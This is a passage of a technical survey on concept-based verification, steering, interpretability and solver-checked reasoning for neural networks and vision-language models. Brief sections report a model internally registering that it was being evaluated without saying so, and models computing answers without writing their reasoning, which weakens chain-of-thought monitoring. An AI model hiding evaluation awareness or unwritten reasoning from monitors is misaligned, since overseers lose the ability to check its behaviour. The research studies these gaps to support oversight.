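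In a simulated navigation task, this method raised the share of true events recognised from 83% to 93% but lowered precision from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, with thresholds chosen from labelled data, the monitor reached an average F1 score of 0.813. Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model given the same task as a question, scored 0.390. The monitor identified the correct order of events in four of five recordings. These results suggest that monitors based on embeddings can work, but five recordings is a small sample, and a stronger vision-language model might have done better.

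The reference images also make the predicates harder to interpret. A picture of a gripper holding a red block also shows a table and particular lighting, and the definition does not specify which of these features matter. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their predicates are not yet fully understandable to people. A caption such as "traffic cone" has a clearer intended meaning, even if CLIP's output does not always reflect it.

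### Which conditions do the test images cover?

Concept predicates can also expose gaps in a test set without anyone labelling the images. SemaLens would count an image as covering "rain" if its CLIP similarity to that word exceeds a chosen threshold, and report how well each condition is covered.

Coverage can be measured in two ways. The first uses CLIP's own embeddings to identify the conditions in the test images. The second maps the embeddings of the network under test into CLIP's space to identify the conditions that network represents. Suppose 1,000 images cover "rain" by the first measure but only 200 by the second. The test set probably covers rain adequately, but the network may fail to represent it in many of the images, or the map may not preserve that information.

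Counting conditions separately can hide missing combinations. A set with 1,000 rainy images and 1,000 night images may contain no rainy nights, so developers should also count the combinations that matter. Errors in the predicates are also more harmful here than in debugging. If CLIP mistakes wet roads for rain, the report shows good coverage of rain and nobody looks for the missing rainy images. A simple safeguard is to have a person check a random sample of the images counted for each condition.

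Mavridou and colleagues plan to fill the gaps by generating images and videos from text descriptions, following event sequences that REACT derives from the requirements. They have not yet reported coverage figures for a real system or shown that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

### Training a correction back into the network

A developer who finds that a model breaks a rule can add that rule to the training objective. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* demonstrates this with Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that trains a network to satisfy fuzzy-logic rules as fully as possible. The predicates in these rules can come from linear classifiers on a hidden layer, so the method also works for networks that are already trained.

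The example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that knows the class "zebra". The authors trained classifiers for concepts such as "stripes" and "member of the horse family", using 150 images of each concept. They then queried the network with the rule "a striped member of the horse family is a zebra", which had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. The network consequently labelled a picture of a quagga as a zebra. The quagga was an extinct animal with brown stripes, and a user may want to keep the two apart. The authors therefore added a correction:

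horse_family(x) and stripes(x) and not black_and_white(x) ⇒ not zebra(x)

This rule had a truth value of 0.09 before retraining and 0.94 after five rounds, by which point the network's "zebra" score for the quagga was down to 0.08. "Horse family and stripes" still had a truth value of 0.97 for the quagga, so retraining had not satisfied the rule by making the network unable to detect the stripes.

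The same framework can impose fairness. In experiments on income, credit risk and repeat offending, the developers added rules requiring equal outcomes for comparable groups, such as men and women in the same credit risk class. The models improved on measures of fairness and classified about as accurately as the best existing methods.

The zebra example shows that the mechanism works, but not that the repaired network is better overall. The paper gives no accuracy for real zebras after the change. A zebra covered in reddish dust, or photographed at sunset, may not register as black and white, and the new rule would then push the network towards the wrong answer. A developer should therefore test a correction on images that resemble the exception but fall outside it.

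Retraining can also invalidate the classifiers that detect the concepts, as it did for the "STOP" symbol in VGG-16. Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest freezing the layers up to the point where the classifiers attach, or retraining the classifiers with the network. Freezing keeps the concepts stable, but retraining then cannot repair a fault in the frozen layers. If the encoder changes, the team has to test the classifiers again on labelled images before relying on any rule that uses them.

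## How far does the approach reach for large language and vision-language models?

The networks tested so far mostly returned a class, a bounding box or a command. Large language and vision-language models return text, so an engineer can check both the computation inside the model and the text itself. For a chest X-ray, checking the computation might mean testing whether the model's embedding contains the concept "fluid" and whether that concept affects the answer. Checking the text means testing whether the diagnosis follows from the findings the model has just written. The text is much easier to check because it already consists of human concepts and the checker doesn't need access to the model's weights. But even if the written argument is correct, the model may not have computed its answer that way.

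### Concept vectors in multimodal models

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for visual concepts in three models with downloadable weights: Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters), InternVL2.5 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). In each model, a vision encoder turns an image into 256 embeddings, one for each patch. A language model then processes these embeddings together with the text prompt.

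The team compared two main ways of finding a concept vector. One takes the weights of a trained classifier, or probe. The other, the centroid method, needs no training. It averages the embeddings of patches that show red, subtracts the overall average, and scales the result to length 1:

v_red = (μ_red − μ_all) / ‖μ_red − μ_all‖

To find out whether the model uses such a vector, the team changed the embeddings while the model was running. This is called steering. For each patch embedding h, the program removes the part that points along "red" and adds the same amount along "blue":

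h′ = h − (h · v_red) v_red + (h · v_red) v_blue

If h = (3, 1, 2), v_red = (1, 0, 0) and v_blue = (0, 1, 0), the new embedding is (0, 4, 2). Steering succeeds if the model now describes a red rose as blue.

The team steered 60 photographs from their true colour to each of five others. In a harder test on artificial images, it tried to turn one object into another, such as a red square into a blue triangle. The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third object unaffected. The "adjusted probe" keeps only the part of the probe vectors that fits a regular arrangement of colours and shapes.

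| Test and method | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colours, adjusted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colours, centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Objects, probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Objects, adjusted probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Objects, centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The centroid vectors worked on photographs with natural lighting, even though they came from artificial images with a single shade of each colour. InternVL2.5 is the exception, since adjusted probes did better there on both tests, so an engineer can't assume that one method suits every model.

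Savietto and colleagues attribute the probes' failure to shortcuts, meaning that a probe learns whatever separates its training images, which may not be what the model uses. For example, suppose the first number in an embedding is redness plus brightness, and the second is brightness alone. The best classifier for red subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Making an object redder changes only the first number, so that change has direction (1, 0). The averages recover this direction if red objects are no brighter than others. The classifier detects red perfectly, but steering along its direction also changes the brightness.

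A probe can thus be good at detection but poor at steering. A runtime monitor only has to detect, so these results don't justify replacing its classifiers with centroids. The comparison is also imperfect, because the colour probes were trained on crowded scenes, while the colour centroids came from images of single shapes.

The vectors also helped to predict errors. The team showed the models images of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. It then grouped the trials by how similar the target's vector was to the closest vector among the other objects. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, both when the target was present (correlations between −0.90 and −0.97) and when it was absent (between −0.69 and −0.88). Grouping removes most of the variation between individual trials, so the correlations overstate how well similarity predicts any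 one answer. Testers could still use the similarities to choose scenes likely to cause errors.

### Which concepts respond to steering?

Colours and shapes are easy cases. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of concepts on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 pairs of matching images, one with the concept and one without, and subtracted the average embedding of the images without it from the average embedding of those with it. They then added the difference to the model's internal values, one layer at a time. The table gives the share of cases in which the model then named the concept, at the best layer and averaged over the six models.

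| Type of concept | Examples | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | happiness, disgust | 75% |
| Object | cat, apple | 59% |
| Visual style | cartoon, Picasso | 26% |
| Abstract concept | justice, danger | 25% |

Safety requirements use abstract words such as "danger". Larger models were not clearly better at abstract concepts. Success rose from 30% to 36% between the small and large versions of Gemma 3, but fell from 17% to 16% between those of Qwen3-VL. These low rates are a good reason to break "danger" down into objects, distances and speeds before writing a rule about it. They do not prove that a concept is missing, since a description of a photograph rarely contains the word "justice" even when the word would fit.

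Steering towards an object worked at only a few layers, while the weaker effect for abstract concepts was spread across many. A classifier attached to a single layer may therefore be adequate for "cat" but miss much of what the model represents about "danger".

### What a proof would have to cover

These experiments support premise 2 for concrete visual concepts, but they prove nothing about untested inputs. With ResNet18, Con_spec had to analyse only a small head. The vectors of Savietto and colleagues lie where image information enters the language model, so the "head" would be the whole language model. Comparing two concepts at that point is still a linear problem, but working out which answers the model can produce is not, because the values pass through dozens of attention layers and the output is free text.

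The solver-checked results in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* reached only the scale of GPT-2 and covered one narrow skill. The smallest model in the steering study by Savietto and colleagues has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2. A team that needs a proof today is better off freezing the large model, training a small classifier on its embedding and verifying only the classifier, as in the safeNLP benchmark.

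### Sparse autoencoders

To use a probe or a centroid, an engineer has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidate concepts from the network's own activity. The idea behind it is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts share them. The autoencoder is a second network that expands an embedding h into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds h from them:

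f = ReLU(E h + b), h ≈ D f + c

Training adjusts E, b, D and c so that the rebuilt embedding is accurate and most features are zero for each input. A person or another model then examines the inputs that activate each feature and gives it a name, such as "bridges" or "legal language". In this basic design, a feature is active exactly when a weighted sum of the numbers in h exceeds a threshold. The values of h that activate a feature therefore form a half-space, as they do for a linear classifier, and a solver can handle them in the same way.

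An autoencoder never rebuilds the embedding perfectly, and small errors can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at one layer of a language model with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. This remains a problem for assurance even if autoencoders have improved since, because a rule about the features does not cover the information that the autoencoder loses.

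The names can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that classifiers, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the time, found brain regions that "predicted" the emotions in the photographs. Assessors can test for this problem by asking for the same extraction on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the concepts look equally convincing there, the method has not shown that training produced them.

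Some researchers now doubt that networks are so tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models have an understandable job. Based on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If these figures hold up, engineers could use some neurons directly as concept predicates, without losing information in a second network. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

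### From complete explanations to useful monitors

Interpretability teams at the leading companies have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it used to focus on breaking a network down into understandable parts and describing how they interact, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

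Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An assurance case could use them to support other safeguards, but not as the basis for its main claim.

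One of the translation methods is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an internal vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, although its text did not mention this. The team confirmed such findings with independent methods.

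That confirmation matters because training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that helps with rebuilding but misleads a human reader. The descriptions did become more informative during training for three Claude models, on the team's own measures. But free text is hard to use with a solver, because someone still has to translate it into predicates.

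Another method, the Jacobian lens, is easier to fit into logic. It reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers by measuring how small changes there affect later computation, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that discards much of the noise. On their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so an engineer could compare the strengths of its concepts as Con_spec does. The results are early, and the team asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

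### Checking a radiology report with a solver

The text a model writes can be inspected without any of these tools. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues built a verifier for models that draft chest X-ray reports (*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, 2026). The "Findings" part of such a report describes what is visible, and the "Impression" part gives the diagnoses. The verifier checks whether the diagnoses follow from the findings.

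A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, first marks each finding on a fixed list of possible findings as true or false. A finding counts as false if the report denies it, leaves it vague or does not mention it. The program then extracts the diagnoses from the Impression by matching words. GPT-5.2 used clinical guidelines to draft the rules that connect findings to diagnoses, and clinicians checked and refined these rules.

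Suppose the report describes a "blunted costophrenic angle", which means that the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm looks filled in. A simplified rule is

costophrenic_blunting ⇒ pleural_effusion

Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. To check the diagnosis, the program gives the solver Z3 the findings, the rules and the negation of the diagnosis:

costophrenic_blunting ∧ (costophrenic_blunting ⇒ pleural_effusion) ∧ ¬pleural_effusion

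No combination of truth values satisfies all three parts, so the findings force the diagnosis. If the Impression also mentions pneumonia and no rule leads there from the findings, the solver finds a consistent case without pneumonia. The verifier then marks pneumonia as unsupported. It runs the same test on diagnoses that the Impression leaves out, which gives four possible results:

| | Findings force the diagnosis | Findings do not force it |
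|---|---|---|
| Impression states it | Supported | Unsupported |
| Impression omits it | Missed | Correctly excluded |

Each check takes milliseconds. But if the findings and rules contradict each other, no combination of truth values satisfies them, so the test marks every diagnosis as supported. An implementation should therefore first check that the findings and rules are consistent.

The verifier checks whether the diagnosis follows from the reported findings, but it doesn't check those findings against the X-ray. If the model mistakes a shadow for a blunted angle and diagnoses an effusion, the report passes even though it is wrong. A report that misses a real effusion in both the findings and the diagnosis also passes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the solver's guarantee of the logic as conditional on accurate findings and a faithful translation. A radiologist still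 has to confirm the findings.

### Seven models under the verifier

The team tested three general models and four trained for medicine, with about 4,000 reports from each. It defined two scores. If D is the set of diagnoses in the Impression and E the set forced by the findings, then

soundness = |E ∩ D| / |D| and completeness = |E ∩ D| / |E|

If the findings entail "effusion" and "enlarged heart" but the Impression lists "effusion" and "pneumonia", both scores are 1/2. Under these definitions, soundness is precision, the share of stated diagnoses that the findings entail, and completeness is recall. Yet the reported figures are very different.

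| Model | Precision | Recall | Reported soundness | Reported completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 53.4% | 35.9% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Lingshu-32B | 61.8% | 42.9% | 96.4% | 92.2% |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 24.1% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 47.5% | 20.0% | 95.6% | 83.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.6% | 54.3% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.5% | 71.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 42.8% | 99.4% | 87.4% |

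Precision and recall are the safer columns to rely on. By these measures, Llava-Vicuna's findings did not support about half of its diagnoses. Qwen3-VL rarely stated an unsupported diagnosis but left out more than half of those its findings entailed. MedGemma-27B had the best balance of precision and recall. Singh and colleagues set a target of at least 99% soundness for clinical use. Qwen3-VL meets this target even though about one in 18 of its stated diagnoses lacks support.

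Two more X-ray datasets, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, include diagnosis labels, so the team could test whether the verifier makes reports more accurate. The team deleted every unsupported diagnosis and compared the rest with the labels. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | CheXpert: recall / precision | NIH-CXR14: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | −9.2 / +0.3 | −5.1 / +8.4 |
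| Lingshu-32B | −6.4 / +1.6 | −4.4 / +10.2 |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | −3.8 / +7.4 | −5.9 / +7.1 |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | −4.2 / +3.3 | −7.8 / +0.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | −6.0 / +1.0 | −3.6 / +4.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | −6.0 / +0.2 | −3.3 / +17.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.1 / +1.3 | −1.0 / +5.2 |

Reported soundness also rose for every model, to between 93% and 98%. Under the original definition it would be exactly 100%, because only supported diagnoses remain after the deletion. The paper must therefore use a different measure here, which it does not define.

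Judging by the reported figures, soundness and completeness appear to be calculated over every pairing of an image with a possible diagnosis. Soundness would be 1 minus the share of pairings in which the model made a false diagnosis, and completeness 1 minus the share in which it missed a true one. If about 21% of the pairings are true diagnoses in CheXpert and 8% in NIH-CXR14, these definitions reproduce every reported change in precision to within about 0.3 points. A program that never diagnosed anything would then score 100% for soundness and 79% for completeness on CheXpert.

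The same calculation gives the recall, which is low. On CheXpert, the models found roughly 10% to 32% of the labelled conditions before the deletion and 6% to 26% afterwards. MedGemma-27B's recall fell from about 14% to 8%. The deletion removed about 42% of its correct diagnoses and 43% of its false ones, so its precision hardly changed. On NIH-CXR14, by contrast, the deletion removed over half of MedGemma-27B's false diagnoses and only about a tenth of its correct ones.

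Singh and colleagues describe the loss of recall as small and clinically advantageous, because fewer false alarms mean fewer unnecessary procedures. The CheXpert figures make this hard to accept, since a deleted diagnosis may be a real illness for which the model failed to write down the evidence. Showing unsupported diagnoses to the radiologist with a warning would be safer than deleting them. The verifier could also suggest diagnoses that follow from the findings but are missing from the Impression, which the deletion experiment did not test.

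### Chains of reasoning and the translation problem

The same method can check a longer argument. Singh and colleagues mention two systems from 2026, VeriCoT and NSF-CoT, that translate a language model's written reasoning into first-order logic and use a solver to check whether the steps follow. First-order logic can express simple true-or-false findings and also relations between things, such as "drug x interacts with drug y".

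Suppose a model writes that a patient takes warfarin, that warfarin prevents blood clots, that combining ibuprofen with such a drug raises the risk of bleeding, and that the patient should therefore avoid ibuprofen. A solver would report that the conclusion does not follow. It needs another premise, that patients should avoid combinations that raise the risk of bleeding. The check exposes this assumption, which most readers would make without noticing, and an engineer can add it as a premise for a doctor to review.

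All of this depends on translating the sentences correctly. "Ibuprofen weakens the effect of aspirin" should become weakens(ibuprofen, aspirin). If the translator swaps the two drugs, the formula is still grammatical, so the solver will draw wrong conclusions from it without reporting an error. *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) measured how closely a translator's formulas matched reference formulas, where 1 means logical equivalence. The average was 0.853 on FOLIO, a general benchmark, and 0.801 on 50 medical claims. On claims about drug interactions, it was only 0.479.

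The translator was a specially trained version of LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one would probably do better. Farrugia and Dingli also describe NL2Logic, a 2026 system that produces grammatically correct formulas 99% of the time. But getting the grammar right is easier than getting the meaning right, as the swapped drugs show. Errors also accumulate across steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being translated correctly and the errors are independent, a ten-step argument will be translated entirely correctly only about 60% of the time.

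The radiology verifier avoids much of this difficulty because its translator fills in a fixed checklist instead of writing a formula. Experts found no errors in the 100 translations they examined, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The verifier also ignores any finding that is not on the checklist.

Even a perfect translation does not show that the premises are true. Farrugia and Dingli check each claim against a database of 98 drug facts from nine sources. Each fact has a trust score based on its digital signature and on how reputable, recent, complete and well corroborated it is. Of the 50 medical claims, the system verified 30, rejected one and returned "indeterminate" for 19. Farrugia and Dingli regard the indeterminate answers as a safety feature, and admitting a gap is better than guessing. An assessor would also want to know how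 many of the 30 verified claims were correct, and whether a system that leaves 38% of claims undecided saves a doctor any work.

### Does written reasoning reflect the computation behind it?

A solver can verify an argument that played no part in producing the answer. For example, a radiology model may decide on "effusion" from the image and then write findings that support it. A model can also work something out internally without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Solver-checked reasoning may therefore cover a shrinking share of what models compute.

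In steering experiments, Deng and colleagues subtracted a concept from a model's internal values. The model stopped mentioning the concept, but internal signals for it grew stronger. If a model doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent inside it. In another test, models recognised the relations between lines in a geometry problem but did not use them to solve it, so a true statement in a model's reasoning may have no influence on its answer.

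Developers can test for such gaps by changing one sentence in the findings, having the model rewrite the Impression, and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If it stays the same when the decisive finding is gone, the model was probably relying on something else. They can also compare the text with concepts read from inside the model, and flag a report that omits fluid although the internal score for "fluid" is high. A more drastic option is to build a system that decides by explicit rules. CogN-Syn, the method in *From Semantics to Symbols*, learns to map text to named concepts and then learns a small set of logical rules over them. Its accuracy is competitive with black-box models, but its rules describe its own decisions and may not describe those of the language model it is meant to explain.

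How much this matters depends on the safety claim. "The report does not contradict itself" is a claim about the text, so the solver can support it regardless of how the model produced the words. For a claim such as "the agent will not act beyond its permissions", a consistent written plan is not enough, because the agent may act on something it never wrote down.

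## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

The proofs, tests and monitors described so far all rely on premise 4, that a predicate called "wheels" tracks whether wheels are present. In the two-dimensional example, changing the direction for "ears" made a proved rule false, although the network stayed the same. Wrong concepts are also hard to notice, because a system can use them and still give the right answers.

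### Right decisions from swapped concepts

Suppose a car must stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network detects the two concepts in the camera image, and a logic program computes the decision from them. The training data contain images and correct decisions but no concept labels. Marconato and colleagues point out that such a network can learn to confuse pedestrians with red lights. Even if it swaps them completely, every decision is still correct, because the rule treats the two concepts alike.

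Swapping the concepts "red light" and "person" becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network with a rule that treats the two differently. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people.

| True scene | Network detects | Normal driving: correct / actual | Emergency: correct / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go / go | go / go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stop / stop | go / stop |
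| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stop / stop | stop / go |
| Both | Both | stop / stop | stop / stop |

In the third row, the ambulance drives on with a person in front of it. The swap also makes explanations wrong, since the system's stated reason for stopping is a red light when it should be a pedestrian.

To define a reasoning shortcut formally, let g be the true concept values in an image. Let α be the function that turns them into the values the network detects, and β the function that computes the decision from concept values. A reasoning shortcut is an α that changes at least one combination of values but satisfies

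β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

In the example, g is a pair (r, p), where r stands for "red light" and p for "pedestrian", β(r, p) is "r or p", and the swap is α(r, p) = (p, r).

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts. Three of the four combinations of the two concepts lead to "stop". The network can map each of these three to any of the three without changing the decision, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. The only combination that leads to "go" must map to itself. One of the 27 mappings is correct, so the other 26 are shortcuts. If the car must also stop for stop signs, seven combinations lead to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 7^7 − 1 = 823,542.

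These counts are for training data that already contain every combination, so collecting more images would not help. Changing the type of logic would not help either, because the same 26 shortcuts exist under both probabilistic and fuzzy logic. Networks do learn shortcuts in practice, as the Scallop model did when it switched a dot on and off instead of tracing paths.

Restricting the network's input helps remove shortcuts. A task with two handwritten bits, where the label records only whether they differ, has 15 shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately with the same function, only one remains, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. For the car, one reader that receives only the traffic light and another that receives only people would leave no shortcuts. But the light and the people appear in the same photograph, so someone would first have to specify which part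 of it each reader receives.

The concepts can be swapped because nobody labelled them. Training a linear classifier on labelled pictures of red lights prevents this swap, but the classifier may instead learn to recognise something that often appears with red lights, such as a junction.

### Do the rules leave only one possible meaning?

Training on several rules can remove shortcuts. Suppose the car's data also include emergencies, which a switch indicates to the program. A red light alone now leads to "stop" in normal driving and "go" in an emergency, while a pedestrian leads to "stop" in both, so the network can no longer confuse the two. By the same count, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. The remaining three concern whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, which makes no difference under either rule.

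*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) turns this idea into an automatic check. A solver takes the rules and the intended meaning of each network output, then searches for a different assignment of meanings that satisfies the same rules. If it finds none, the rules fix the concepts uniquely.

In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. Even if each digit must be used exactly once, eight assignments satisfy the rules, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts. An expert can resolve the ambiguity by stating the meaning of two outputs. If the first output means 0, the last must mean 3, and stating the meaning of either middle output settles the other.

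Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped is not enough, because the rules may still allow three or more to be rearranged together. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two breaks a rule, but changing all three to 1, 2 and 0 does not.

The team applied the check to eight standard tasks, four of which are in the table. "Repair" is the number of outputs whose meaning had to be fixed by hand to remove all the shortcuts, when several outputs could share a meaning.

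| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each meaning is used once | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (abstract patterns) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (dashcam images) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

For driving, the repair fixed the meaning of all 21 outputs, so the rules did not save an expert from defining any of the concepts. The same is true of the abstract patterns. On SDD-OIA, another driving task with 21 outputs, the repair did not succeed within its limit of 100 rounds. This is puzzling, because each round fixes a new output and no ambiguity can remain after 21 rounds.

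The driving counts also come from a few artificial examples rather than the full training set. Adding examples can only reduce the number of shortcuts, so the full training set may allow fewer than 10,000.

The check is practical, taking about half a second on the driving tasks. However, Takemura and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The check is probably most useful as an early warning. If the solver finds a second meaning for "pedestrian", the team knows before training that it needs concept labels or another rule.

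### Concepts labelled by a vision-language model

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly have a vision-language model do it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what this does to concept bottleneck models. They used three collections of images:

- Shapes3d, computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts such as "red floor", where the task is to spot a red pill-shaped object
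- CelebA, photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses", where the task is to predict gender
- CUB, photographs of birds with 112 concepts such as "striped wing", where the task is to name one of 200 species

The quality of the labels varied widely. On the birds, Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, achieved 97% precision and 90% recall. On CelebA, the best labels came from LLaVA, which answers questions about images, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On Shapes3d, no labeller exceeded 32% precision, although its colours and simple shapes look like the easiest concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-generated scenes differ too much from the photographs these models were trained on.

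The next table compares bottlenecks trained on expert labels with two trained on labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO. Concept AUC measures how well the scores separate images with a concept from images without it, and 0.5 again means guessing. Disentanglement is 1 if each score carries information about only one true concept, and 0 if it carries equal information about all of them. The concept AUCs come from a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), because the values in the 2025 study are much lower and hard to reconcile with those in the follow-up.

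| Images and labels | F1 for the answer | Concept AUC | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, experts | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| CUB, experts | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| CUB, CLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
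| CUB, Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

A model's correct answers are poor evidence that it has learned the right concepts. On the bird images, the model with CLIP labels identified species almost as well as the one with expert labels, although its concept scores were no better than guesses. Its image encoder had already trained on the same 200 species, so the scores labelled as wing and beak concepts could carry information about the species instead.

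Debole and colleagues also conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are only weakly related. Their results support this for leakage, which did not follow concept accuracy, but not for disentanglement, which rose with it on all three collections.

The labellers in this study are old or small by late-2026 standards, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes with red floors. But better labels alone would not fix leakage, because it also affects models trained by experts.

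### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that helps predict the answer but does not belong to the concept. For example, a model that predicts gender might adjust its score for "young" according to gender. The score could still separate young people from old ones fairly well, so a test of concept accuracy might not reveal the problem.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts from the least to the most informative about the answer. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first concept and another on the model's scores for it, then repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on. If the scores predict the answer better than the true values do, they must contain something extra. Let T_i and P_i be the F1 scores that the true values and the model's scores achieve with the first i concepts. Then

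leakage = Σ max(P_i − T_i, 0) / Σ (1 − T_i)

Suppose there are two concepts. The true values achieve 0.5 with one concept and 0.9 with both, while the model's scores achieve 0.8 and 0.9. The leakage is then 0.3/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.5.

| Labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

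With expert labels on CelebA, "big lips" and "bald" leaked the most. The extreme value for LLaVA may partly come from the questions, which each began by stating the image's class. LLaVA therefore had the correct answer before it judged the concepts.

A model can have low leakage and still get the concepts wrong. The CLIP model for birds has a leakage of 0.01 even though its concept scores are close to guesswork. The measure only detects information beyond what the true concepts would provide, and the true concepts of a bird already reveal a lot about its species.

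Leakage can make rules misleadingly easy to prove. For example, one Con_spec rule requires "wheels" to be stronger than "ears" whenever the network answers "truck". If the score for "wheels" contains information about the class "truck", the rule partly compares the answer with itself. It may then hold even for trucks whose wheels the network has not detected. Choosing predicates because they hold on most training images, as Mangal and colleagues did, does not prevent this.

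A long list of concepts allows more leakage. With the three-number embeddings used earlier, the scores along any three directions that do not lie in one plane contain all the information in the embedding, so a linear classifier can recover it whatever the directions are called. The same is true of larger embeddings given enough directions, even random ones. Earlier versions of these bird classifiers used between 370 and more than 2,000 concepts, including "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice", neither of which is visible in a photograph of a bird.

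One response is to limit how many concepts can contribute to a decision. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) proposes a measure of this number so that developers can compare models fairly, and reports better concept predictions than earlier bottlenecks at the same limit. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* instead inserts a non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier, intended to make accuracy depend on whether the concepts are relevant.

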